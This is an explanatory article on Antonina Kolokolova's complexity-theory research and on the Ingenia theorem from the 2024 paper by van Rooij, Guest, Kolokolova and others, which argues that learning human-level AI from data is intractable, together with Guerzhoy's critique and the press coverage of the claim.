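# Antonina Kolokolova and the argument that learning human-level AI from data is computationally intractable

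## Kolokolova's research and the complexity theory behind the argument

Antonina Kolokolova is a complexity theorist at Memorial University of Newfoundland. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computational problem needs, whatever program is used to solve it. With van Rooij, Guest and three others, she co-wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle the open-ended range of problems that people can. They say they have proved that building AGI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a feasible amount of time once the situations involved become complicated. They think any system that engineers build in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that only appears human-like. Guerzhoy disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic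 Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), arguing that it covers learning from arbitrary data and that the authors never showed that data about human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Kolokolova took her doctorate at the University of Toronto under Stephen Cook, one of the founders of complexity theory. She defended her thesis in October 2004, was affiliated with the Mathematical Institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences, held a postdoctoral post at Simon Fraser University, and moved to Memorial University of Newfoundland in the summer of 2007. Her Memorial homepage describes her as an associate professor working on complexity theory and logic, including proof complexity, which studies how long or how sophisticated the proof of a statement has to be. The Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences (PIMS, 2019) opened its announcement of one of her talks with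 a question that fits much of this work: "How does representation of a problem affect the complexity of solving it?" She has also done some applied machine learning, and the publication list *Antonina Kolokolova* includes a 2020 paper on generating Irish music with a neural network and a 2022 paper on synthetic bank transactions.

### Hard problems and easy cases

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length n of the input. They call it efficient if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The definition allows any fixed power because a stricter one would depend on the design of the machine. Kolokolova (2016) illustrates this in *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, a survey chapter published the following year. A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with one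 tape needs roughly n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about 2n. The time limit must hold for every input of a given length, even the hardest, so it is a worst-case measure.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem that seems to have no efficient algorithm. The task is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", that must all hold. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but searching through all of them can take far too long. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years. The class NP consists of problems like SAT, where a short solution can be checked in polynomial time. The class P consists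 of the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether P and NP are the same is the central open question of the field, and most researchers expect that they differ.

Cook showed in 1971 that SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. He used a reduction, which is a way of solving one problem efficiently with a solver for another. For example, suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries share one. Each country gets three variables ("France is red", "France is blue", "France is green"), and clauses require every country to have a colour and forbid neighbours from sharing one. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the colouring exists, so a fast SAT solver could be used to colour maps quickly. Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT in some such way. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated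 into it like this, and an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

To show that a new problem is hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it, which means showing that a fast solver for the new problem would also solve the hard one. Beginners often get the direction backwards, but translating an easy problem into SAT doesn't show that the easy problem is hard. The 2024 paper on AGI takes the standard approach and reduces a known hard problem to the problem of learning human-like behaviour.

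NP-hardness is a property of a whole set of inputs, and that set can contain large subsets that are easy to solve. SAT is NP-hard, for example, but its formulas include all those of 2-SAT, which can be solved in polynomial time. In 2-SAT every clause has at most two parts, so a clause "x or y" means that if either part is false, the other must be true. To solve a formula, one can set a variable to true and follow the forced consequences. If they contradict each other, one goes back and sets the variable to false, and if that also fails, the formula has no solution. If either choice leads to no contradiction, one can keep it, since every clause it touched now holds, and continue with the remaining variables.

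Cook's theorem is therefore little help in judging how hard a particular formula is; one has to examine the formula itself. (Strictly speaking, only an infinite family of formulas can be easy or hard, since a single formula's answer is just "yes" or "no" and could be built into a program.) Engineers routinely run SAT solvers on enormous formulas that come from checking computer chips, and the solvers often finish quickly. Kolokolova has co-written work on the structure of such practical formulas. Guerzhoy uses 2-SAT as an analogy for the dispute about AGI, with human behaviour in place of the particular formula.

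### Learning a function from samples

In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave what became the standard mathematical account of learning from examples. A learner tries to predict an unknown function f, knowing only that f belongs to some class, such as the functions that small programs can compute. It sees pairs (x, f(x)), where the inputs x are drawn at random from an unknown distribution D, and must produce a program that predicts f on new inputs from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a program good enough that the probability that it is wrong on a new input is at most ε. This is why the model is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. An efficient learner must do this in time polynomial in the size of the inputs, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ.

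Valiant's definition requires the learner to succeed for every function in the class and every distribution D. A proof that no efficient learner exists may therefore depend on one very peculiar function, or on a distribution that would never occur in practice.

The obstacle to learning is usually computation time, not lack of data. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of length at most k bits, so roughly (k + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to rule out, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such program with an error rate above ε. Any short program that fits all the examples is then accurate enough, but finding one by trying them all takes time exponential in k. If P equalled NP, this search would be fast, because it is quick to check whether a given program fits the examples, provided the program itself runs quickly. So every claim that some class of efficiently computable functions is unlearnable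 depends on an unproved assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

The best reason to believe such claims comes from cryptography. Cryptographers design functions that are fast to compute with a secret key but look like noise to anyone without it. If a learner could observe such a function and then predict its next value slightly better than a coin flip, that ability could be used to tell the function from noise, so the function would be insecure. If secure functions like this exist, small programs as a class are therefore not efficiently learnable. Guerzhoy gives cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to undo, as an example of behaviour that is easy to generate but hard to learn. He treats the general fact as well known since Valiant's paper.

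### Learning algorithms from natural proofs

Kolokolova's best-known result on learning gives a partial, positive answer to the question of which classes of functions are simple enough to learn. It appears in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016), which she wrote with Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo and Valentine Kabanets. Chou (2018) called it a breakthrough in lecture notes on the paper.

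The paper concerns Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turn n input bits into one output bit. Theorists have long tried to prove lower bounds, meaning proofs that small circuits of some type cannot compute a certain function. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most such proofs contain a hidden test for complexity. They called a proof natural if it supplies a property of functions that meets three conditions:

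- No function that the small circuits can compute has the property.
- A large share of all functions have it.
- Given the full table of a function's values, one can check for the property efficiently.

Kolokolova illustrates this with parity, the function that outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The class AC⁰ consists of circuits of polynomial size whose depth (the number of layers of gates) stays fixed as the input grows. Fixing enough of such a circuit's input bits at random very probably makes its output constant. Parity never becomes constant while even one bit is free, so AC⁰ circuits cannot compute it. The property "does not become constant when most inputs are fixed" is natural because random functions have it, AC⁰ functions lack it, and one can check it by going through the truth table.

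A test of this kind separates simple functions from random ones, but it only returns a yes or a no. Carmosino and colleagues found a way to use it to produce a working copy of an unknown simple function f. They start from a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The construction fixes L sets of positions in the seed. Each set has n positions, and any two sets share at most log L of them. Bit i of the output is the value of f on the seed bits in set i.

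When f is hard to compute, the long string looks random, as Nisan and Wigderson intended. Here f is easy to compute, so the output, read as a table of values, describes a function that is itself simple, and the natural test can tell it from a random table. Kolokolova and her co-authors call this "play-to-lose" because they build a generator of random-looking strings intending it to fail.

The learner can use this failure to predict f. Suppose the bits of a truly random string are replaced, from left to right, with the generator's bits. The test classifies the string as random at least half the time at the start and never at the end, so at some position i, replacing a single bit must change the probability that the test classifies the string as random. The test's result therefore gives a little information about bit i, which is a value of f. To predict f on an input x, the learner puts x into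 the seed at the positions of set i, fills in the earlier output bits correctly, guesses bit i and all later bits at random, and runs the test. If the test classifies the string as simple, the learner keeps its guess for bit i. Otherwise, it flips the guess.

Filling in the earlier bits requires values of f that the learner does not yet have. Because the sets overlap so little, only a manageable number of inputs can come up, and the learner queries f on all of them in advance. The resulting circuit is correct on barely more than half of all inputs. To do better, the learner runs the procedure on an amplified version of f, which combines many copies of f so that a circuit that does slightly better than guessing on the combination can be converted into one that is correct for f on almost all inputs.

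The method gives the first learning algorithm for AC⁰[p] when applied to lower bounds that Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved in 1987. AC⁰[p] is the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that may also contain gates for counting modulo a prime p. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent of n is a power of log n. That is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exhaustive search. Stronger lower bounds give faster algorithms. A natural proof against circuits of fully exponential size would give a polynomial-time learner, but the known bounds for AC⁰[p] are somewhat weaker.

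The conditions are much easier for the learner than Valiant's. The learner may choose inputs and ask for the value of f on them (membership queries), whereas in Valiant's model it must learn from the examples it is given. Its accuracy is measured over the uniform distribution, where all inputs are equally likely, rather than over an arbitrary one. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, asked how far one can loosen these restrictions. A 2017 follow-up by the original four authors, *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, extended the method to functions that are only close to the simple class, still with queries and the uniform distribution.

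The 2016 theorem therefore does not conflict with the 2024 paper, in which the learner receives samples from an almost arbitrary distribution. Its method also cannot extend to all small circuits if cryptography is sound. Razborov and Rudich showed that, if strong enough generators of random-looking strings exist, no natural proof works against general circuits of polynomial size, because the test it provides would distinguish the generators' output from truly random strings.

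The Minimum Circuit Size Problem provides a closer mathematical link between the two papers. The task is to decide, given the full table of a function, whether a circuit below a given size computes it. Carmosino and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for this problem would make every function with small circuits learnable, under the same favorable conditions. The 2024 proof relies on a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara, which comes from work on the hardness of learning programs and of solving a variant of this problem in which part of the table is missing.

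Much of Kolokolova's other research is about why questions like P versus NP are hard to settle. Her chapter on barriers recasts three known obstacles, including natural proofs, as statements about which logical theories are too weak to settle such questions. Two papers from 2025 continue this work. In *Provability of the Circuit Size Hierarchy and Its Consequences*, Carmosino, Kabanets and colleagues (2025) studied how strong a logical theory must be to prove that larger circuits can compute more functions. They found that a proof in a certain weak theory would yield new circuit lower bounds. In *Kolmogorov's Approach to P vs NP*, Kabanets and Kolokolova (2025) took up a suggestion that Andrei Kolmogorov made in the late 1960s about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. He thought that disproving a certain rule for adding up such lengths might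 be a way to prove P ≠ NP. Kabanets and Kolokolova showed that, for one version of the rule, disproving it is equivalent to proving P ≠ NP, provided that a related problem about program length is NP-hard.

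## How the proof of the Ingenia theorem works

Van Rooij and colleagues build their proof around a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to create human-level AI by machine learning. They give Dr. Ingenia much better conditions than any real engineer has. The training data record what people might do in different situations, without errors or irrelevant detail, and Dr. Ingenia can draw random samples from the true distribution of human behaviour. Real training data come largely from the internet, and engineers often don't know who produced an item or in what situation. Dr. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The only question is whether any such method could finish in a feasible amount of time.

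For the sake of argument, the authors also accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation. This assumption guarantees that at least one program produces human behaviour, namely the one people run, and many others may come close to it.

These generous conditions are meant to strengthen the conclusion. If learning is infeasible even with perfect data and a free choice of method, noisy data can only make it harder. The authors therefore present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. This reasoning is sound as long as the formal problem is an easier version of the real one, which depends heavily on exactly how the formal problem is defined.

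### The learning problem

The authors call the formal problem AI-by-Learning. They write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour b as a string of m bits, so n measures how complicated the situations are. Samples from the distribution D are pairs (s, b). Each situation s has a set B_s of acceptable behaviours, meaning those a human might display in it. B_s is always smaller than B, the set of all possible behaviours, so in every situation some behaviours are wrong.

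Dr. Ingenia receives a number K and a way of sampling from D, and must produce a program A that is at most K bits long. K represents the computer memory available for storing the program. Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, which gives a new problem with a larger K. The program counts as human-like if it meets the condition

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn at random from D. The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is acceptable. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen blindly would be acceptable, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that. (For the right side to be a single number, every situation must have the same number of acceptable behaviours, which is a simplification.)

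The condition is very weak compared with any ordinary standard for human-like behaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 20 of them are acceptable in each situation. Choosing at random succeeds 2% of the time, so with ε = 0.01 a program passes if it behaves acceptably 3% of the time. The program also doesn't need to match how often people choose each behaviour, since any member of B_s counts as acceptable.

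The learning method also only has to produce a passing program with probability δ(n), because an unlucky set of samples might mislead it. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be arbitrarily small, provided they are "non-negligible". A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed d, f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ for all sufficiently large n. For example, 1/n³ is non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not. At n = 100, 1/n³ is one in a million, while 1/2ⁿ is less than one in 10³⁰.

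The line falls there because someone has to be able to detect the advantage. It takes roughly 1/ε² samples to tell a program that beats chance by ε from one that is only guessing, which is polynomial in n if ε is 1/nᵈ but exponential if ε is 1/2ⁿ.

The authors require that Dr. Ingenia's programming language can express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines, which rules out trivial classes of program. They also allow the assumption that every program in the language runs in polynomial time. Under that assumption, the difficulty has to come from finding the program, so a critic can't attribute it to programs that are slow to run.

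### The hard problem behind the proof

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The authors prove it by reducing a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to AI-by-Learning. They call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition.

The input is a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y) from a distribution D, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

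- **Perfect:** some efficient program M of size at most k always predicts y correctly, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- **Chance:** every program M of size at most k has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The task is to decide which case it is. Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the success probability δ(n). The term added to 1/2 is negligible. For example, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰ when δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000.

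These cases would be easy to tell apart if someone supplied a program, since a few dozen samples are enough to distinguish a program that is always right from one that is right half the time. But nobody supplies one, and there are about 2ᵏ candidates to search through.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the cases apart is NP-hard. Around 1990, the complexity theorist Ker-I Ko had asked how hard it is to learn efficient programs, and had shown that the most common style of proof in complexity theory could not show this problem to be NP-hard.

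Hirahara starts from a known NP-hard problem about formulas that contain AND and OR but no NOT. The task is to make such a formula true while setting as few variables as possible to true. Even approximating the smallest number is NP-hard. For example, a formula could describe who may open a safe. If the formula is "(Ann and Bob) or (Ann and Carol and Dave)", the smallest group that can open the safe has two people.

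He turns this into a prediction problem with a technique called secret sharing. For each sample he picks a random bit y, the secret, and splits it into shares, one for each person. Any group allowed to open the safe can work out y from its shares, and any other group learns nothing about y. If the rule were just "Ann and Bob", Ann could receive a random bit r, and Bob could receive r when y is 0 and the opposite of r when y is 1. They could then find y by comparing their shares, but either share alone would reveal nothing about it.

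Hirahara then encrypts the shares. Each person i has a key fᵢ, a random string of λ bits that stays the same from sample to sample. For each sample, Hirahara draws a new random table of bits zᵢ, multiplies the key by the table (with arithmetic modulo 2), and adds the result to the person's share. The input x consists of all the tables and all the encrypted shares. A program that contains the key fᵢ can repeat the multiplication and recover the share, but a program without the key receives only random bits.

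Suppose some group of θ people can open the safe. A program that contains their θ keys always predicts y and is only about θλ bits long. If instead every group that can open the safe is much larger than θ, a program of that size doesn't have room for enough keys. The keys are random, so no program can compress them, and Hirahara shows that a program without enough of them does almost no better than guessing. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore determine whether a small group can open the safe.

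The size limit is essential. When only a large group can open the safe, a perfect program still exists and is easy to find, but it exceeds the limit. Every step of Hirahara's construction adds bits modulo 2, so y is always the sum of some of the bits of x. He points out that Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for solving linear equations) therefore quickly finds a rule that fits the samples. Writing down the rule takes about n bits, because it must list which of the n bits of x to add.

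These instances can therefore be hard only when k is less than about n, which means the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. Dr. Ingenia could deal with them by buying enough memory to raise K slightly above n. Real neural networks are usually far larger than any one input, so this part of the proof concerns a rather unusual kind of learning.

The general conclusion doesn't depend on that quirk, though, under a stronger assumption than Hirahara needs. If secure cryptography exists, efficient learners fail even when they may return a much larger program. In 2022 Hirahara said that proving NP-hardness for learners that may return any efficient program was an open problem.

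### The assumption

Like other results based on NP-hardness, the Ingenia theorem is conditional. The usual condition is P ≠ NP, but Hirahara's reduction picks its keys at random, so the theorem needs a slightly different condition, that some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm. A fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, combined with his reduction, would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

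The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error on every input. This implies P ≠ NP, since every problem in P is also in BPP. Most complexity theorists expect P and BPP to be the same class, which would make the two assumptions equivalent. Few people in the field would object to the theorem because of this assumption.

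### From a learner to a contradiction

Suppose that somebody had a learner that solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are then two possible behaviours, and in Hirahara's distributions exactly one of them is correct for each x, so chance level is 1/2. The procedure has four steps:

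1. Run the learner on samples from D to get a program A.
2. Draw fresh samples and count how often A predicts y correctly.
3. Repeat this many times, and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above 1/2, and "chance" if it is not.

The second step has to use fresh samples because a program that had merely memorised the samples the learner saw would score well on them without being able to predict anything new.

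For example, if δ(n) = 0.1 and ε(n) = 0.05, the learner has at least a 10% chance of producing a program that is right at least 55% of the time, whenever a suitable program exists. The procedure could run the learner 50 times, test each program on 10,000 fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if the best program gets more than 52.5% of them right.

If the perfect case holds, a suitable program exists, so the learner's guarantee applies. The probability that all 50 runs fail is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even if at least one run succeeds, the procedure could still go wrong, because the good program might score 52.5% or less in its test by chance. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, presented in the lecture slides *Concentration* (Aubrun, Garivier and Gribonval, 2020), the average of N independent tests falls short of the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). With N =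 10,000 and t = 0.025, this is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

In the chance case, no suitable program exists and the learner's guarantee doesn't apply. The learner might return a useless program or keep running, so the procedure stops it after its normal time limit. Every program of size at most k has a true accuracy of almost exactly 1/2, so the procedure gives the wrong answer only if one of the 50 programs scores above 52.5% by luck. The same bound applies to each program, which makes the total probability of an error at most about 50 times 4 in a million, or 0.02%.

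The procedure is therefore right more than 99% of the time in either case. It also remains feasible when the learner is much weaker. If δ(n) and ε(n) were both as low as 1/n, about 5n runs would be enough, and the number of test samples for each run would grow only slightly faster than n². Apart from running the learner, the procedure only samples, runs programs and counts, so it runs in polynomial time if the learner does.

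That would put every problem in NP inside BPP. So if NP is not contained in BPP, the supposed learner cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a method that nobody has thought of, or one that combines learning with something else.

### The distributions that the theorem covers

The contradiction arises because the learner has to succeed on Hirahara's distributions, whose samples are encrypted shares of random bits rather than records of human behaviour. The formal definition of AI-by-Learning permits this because it places hardly any restriction on D, the distribution the samples come from. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution" and lets D be any distribution that an efficient program can generate.

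The result is that, if NP is not contained in BPP, no polynomial-time learning method succeeds for every distribution that the definition allows. For each method, there are some D and K for which a suitable program exists but the method doesn't find one with the required probability. A different method may find the same D easy.

A theorem of this kind has to cover many distributions, just as only an infinite family of formulas can be hard. If D were fixed as the actual distribution of human behaviour, and some program of a fixed size produced it, a method that ignored the data and printed that program would count as efficient. This would be true even though nobody knows how to write the program. To prove that learning human behaviour in particular is intractable, one would have to define a set of distributions that human behaviour might follow and show that no efficient method can learn all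 of them.

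## What the authors conclude about AGI and cognitive science

Van Rooij and colleagues direct the Ingenia theorem mainly at technology companies that describe AGI as inevitable and close. They think these companies wrongly infer that because a human-like program could exist in principle, engineers will soon build one, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

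### Whether AGI is inevitable

The authors treat building AGI as a search through a space of possible programs. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed needs a procedure that is certain to find the right program, if there is one, in a realistic amount of time. Whoever makes that claim must show that such a procedure can exist and that they have it. If no tractable procedure solves AI-by-Learning, nobody can show either.

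This puts the burden of proof on the people making the prediction, which seems fair. Steady improvement isn't enough evidence, because a method can do well in simple situations and become hopelessly slow in complicated ones. The authors expect machine learning to follow this pattern, needing astronomical amounts of time and numbers of samples as n grows.

The argument needs the premise that calling something inevitable requires a guarantee covering every version of the problem. People are often confident without one. Chip designers, for example, expect a SAT solver to finish on their next circuit because it finished on many similar ones. A company wouldn't need a guaranteed procedure to say only that AGI is likely.

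The authors also make the stronger claim that any system built in "the next few decades or so" is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The theorem gives neither a probability nor a running time, since the time needed for an intractable problem can outgrow every fixed power of n slowly. For example, a method that took n^(log log n) steps would be intractable, but at n = 1,000 it would need only about 9 billion steps (with logarithms to base 2), which a laptop can do in seconds. To get from the theorem to "astronomically unlikely", one would need to know how hard human behaviour is to learn for situations of the size people face.

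### Decoys

The authors apply the same reasoning to existing AI systems. Engineers made each one either with a tractable procedure or by cutting short a procedure that would have run too long. Neither method can solve an intractable problem, so the authors conclude that all these systems fail even the theorem's very weak condition for being human-like and are therefore decoys.

Taken literally, this claim is much stronger than saying that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't. A system that fails the theorem's condition would be barely more likely to behave acceptably than one that chose its behaviour at random.

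The authors also say that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" no matter how much it improves. The error rate matters more than this count, which can be huge even for a program that is rarely wrong. There are 2ⁿ situations of n bits, so at n = 100 a program that was wrong in only one situation in a million would still be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them.

Many people find current systems impressively human-like, which the authors attribute to weak testing. They say AI researchers tend to treat beating the previous best score as accuracy, although a score only measures performance on one dataset by one metric. Systems that look human-like in loose tests turn out to differ greatly from humans in stricter ones. Anyone who finds an AI very human-like, they write, is "not testing it critically enough". This claim predicts that strict tests will find large differences, but it is hard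 to refute because a good result can always be blamed on a lenient test.

The conclusion about decoys assumes that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which existing methods fail, but the theorem doesn't show this. Without that assumption, the same reasoning would imply that no SAT solver stopped after an hour could have solved its formula.

### Building a mind in parts

Van Rooij and colleagues give two reasons why engineers couldn't avoid the problem by building separate systems for vision, language and planning and then connecting them.

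The authors argue that capacities like reasoning and language are as open-ended as the whole mind, because they can draw on anything a person knows. They therefore think the theorem applies to each capacity separately. They accept that a program can play chess, which has a fixed board and a small set of rules. But a person playing chess can also wonder why their opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the scene in a novel.

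This needs more support than they give it, because a problem can have an unlimited range of inputs and still be easy, as with adding numbers of any length. They would have to show that each capacity is hard to learn, not only that it is open-ended.

Their other reason is a proof by contradiction. Suppose engineers could both build all the parts and assemble them in a feasible amount of time. They would then have a tractable way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out. So even if the parts were easy to build, assembling them would be intractable.

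The logic is sound as long as the whole is intractable, but to show that it is, the argument needs the same premise as the one about decoys. Engineers only have to assemble one kind of mind. They could find a way to connect vision and language that works for human behaviour but not for Hirahara's encrypted data, without contradicting the theorem.

### Makeism

Most of the paper's practical advice is for cognitive scientists. The authors want them to give up a view they call "makeism", which has three parts:

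- (a) It is possible to build cognition in a computer.
- (b) Building cognition is enough to explain it.
- (c) Building cognition is necessary to explain it.

All makeists, as the authors define the term, believe (b), and some also believe (c). Both beliefs are poor guides to research if (a) is false, which the authors take the Ingenia theorem to show.

They cite Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, as an early example. Speaking in 1957 about the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future".

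Wendy Lehnert's 1977 work on question answering is a subtler case. She asked what experiment could possibly explain how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" She proposed writing a program based on a theory of how they do it, then running it to see where it breaks down. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that experiments alone are too limited and that a model's failures are informative, but they read her as encouraging (a) and (b), and perhaps leaving room for (c).

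The authors blame makeism for the decline of this kind of research, saying that enthusiasm faded because the task was infeasible. The theorem doesn't fit that history well, because Simon and Lehnert wrote programs by hand, starting from ideas about how people think, whereas the theorem is about finding a program from samples of behaviour. Dr. Ingenia could also write code by hand, but in the formal problem the samples are the only information about the mind.

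Their case against (b) is stronger because it doesn't depend on the theorem. A computer can sort a list with many different algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on a computer, in a brain, through water pipes or across a group of people following instructions. The sorted list doesn't reveal which algorithm produced it. Similarly, a machine that behaved exactly like a person might work quite differently inside, so building it wouldn't be enough to explain human cognition.

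### Computationalism without makeism

The authors want to keep the idea that cognition is computation and use it to test theories. A researcher can describe a capacity as a computational problem, specifying its inputs and outputs, without deciding which algorithm the mind uses or how neurons carry it out. This separation of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Mathematical analysis can then show what the theory implies, including whether the problem can be solved in a feasible time. Computer simulations can still show that a proposed mechanism could produce some effect, but they shouldn't be taken as evidence that the brain works that way.

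If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, the authors recommend looking for the smallest revision that makes the problem tractable and keeps the idea behind the theory. For example, a theory might say that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent set of beliefs. A person should then accept both or reject both of two beliefs that support each other, and accept exactly one of two that conflict. Satisfying as many of these constraints as possible is NP-hard.

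A theorist could revise the theory to say that people manage this only when few beliefs conflict. With k conflicting pairs, there are at most 4ᵏ ways to settle the beliefs in those pairs, and for each one a standard algorithm quickly finds the best choice for the other beliefs. Five conflicts give at most 1,024 cases, even for someone with thousands of beliefs. The revised theory can be tested, because it predicts that people should struggle when they have more conflicts but not simply when they have more beliefs.

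A defender of machine learning could use the same reasoning to argue that, if people cope because the problems they meet are easier than the worst case, their behaviour might also be easier to learn than the worst case. The authors apply this kind of revision to theories of the mind but not to AI-by-Learning.

They admit that their approach is slow and that many theories will always fit the same data. But they think cognitive science can't go any faster, because neither creating minds nor explaining them can be automated.

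### The press release and its coverage

The paper first circulated as a preprint in August 2023. It had about 22,000 views and 6,000 downloads by the following June, according to a repost of van Rooij and colleagues' preprint page. When the journal published it in September 2024, Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, issued a press release with stronger wording.

The paper uses the word "intractable" and discusses the next few decades. In the release, van Rooij called AGI with human-level cognition "impossible", though she repeated the paper's distinction between what is possible in principle and what is feasible. Guest said there would never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning, because humanity would run out of natural resources long before getting close. To illustrate how complicated everyday situations can become, van Rooij said that people in a conversation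 may draw on something they heard fifteen minutes ago, a year ago or half a lifetime ago.

The headlines went further still. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* carried the release with "ever" added at the end of the headline. The Dutch IT magazine Computable published what was largely a translation of the release under the title *Radboud Universiteit ai wordt nooit slimmer dan mens* (2024), which means that AI will never be smarter than humans. The paper makes a different claim. Its theorem is about matching human behaviour, and a machine could be better than people at most tasks without behaving like them.

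Computable quoted only van Rooij and Guest, and no outside expert. It listed Memorial University of Newfoundland among the institutions involved but didn't name Kolokolova. It also left out the theorem's condition that NP is not contained in BPP.

Some of the magazine's readers objected in the comments that the researchers had forgotten about the exponential growth of computing power. This growth would help less than these readers seem to think if the authors are right about the difficulty. If each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the computation needed for learning, doubling the available computing power would let engineers handle descriptions only one bit longer.

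Guest takes a harder line on her website, olivia.science, where a passage in *Critical AI* attributes the idea that human-like systems are a "sensible or possible goal" to circular reasoning and anthropomorphism. The 2024 paper instead assumes, for the sake of argument, that a human-like program exists.

### Replacing research participants with AI

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the argument, without Kolokolova, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Some psychologists have proposed replacing human participants with AI systems, since a model can complete thousands of questionnaires cheaply. Van Rooij and Guest reply that these systems are decoys. They cite the 2024 paper as showing that training AI to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this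 way.

Radboud University's accompanying press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, also leaves out the reference to decades. In it, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even with astronomical resources.

Their warning about using AI systems in place of human participants would hold even if human behaviour were easy to learn. A psychologist who runs a new experiment on an AI system wants to know how people would respond. However well the system has matched people before, the only sure way to check that it does so this time is to run the experiment on people too.

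Van Rooij and Guest also discuss using AI systems as theories of the mind, and they compare prediction with explanation. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone understood that the moon's gravity causes them. The tables were accurate, but they didn't explain the tides. An AI system could likewise predict what people will do without helping psychologists understand why.

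## Objections to the proof and the replies

Guerzhoy, who works at the University of Toronto, posted his critique in November 2024. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published the critique in 2026. He argues that nobody has proved learning AGI from data intractable, because the theorem is about something other than human behaviour. He doesn't claim that such learning is tractable. Neither Kolokolova nor her co-authors appear to have published a reply. Van Rooij and Guest cited the theorem again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* but didn't discuss the objection, so the case for their side is mostly in the original paper.

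### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

The proof replaces records of human behaviour with samples from any "polytime-sampleable" distribution, one from which a computer can generate examples in polynomial time. Guerzhoy objects that the authors never justify this replacement. They show that some distributions of this kind are unlearnable and conclude that human behaviour is too.

He applies the same reasoning to ImageNet, over a million photographs that people have labelled by what they show. Each photograph corresponds to a situation, and its label to a behaviour. The proof would then show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Yet engineers have been training good classifiers on ImageNet since 2012. The standard version has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, while neural networks now classify most of the photographs correctly. The reduction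 is sound, so the mistake must lie in the step from "some distributions are hard" to "this one is hard".

A defender could reply that ImageNet photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability is about what happens as inputs grow. That's true, but people also only face situations of limited size. If limited size is a reason not to count success on ImageNet as evidence against the theorem, it is also a reason not to count the theorem as evidence against success at the scale of human life.

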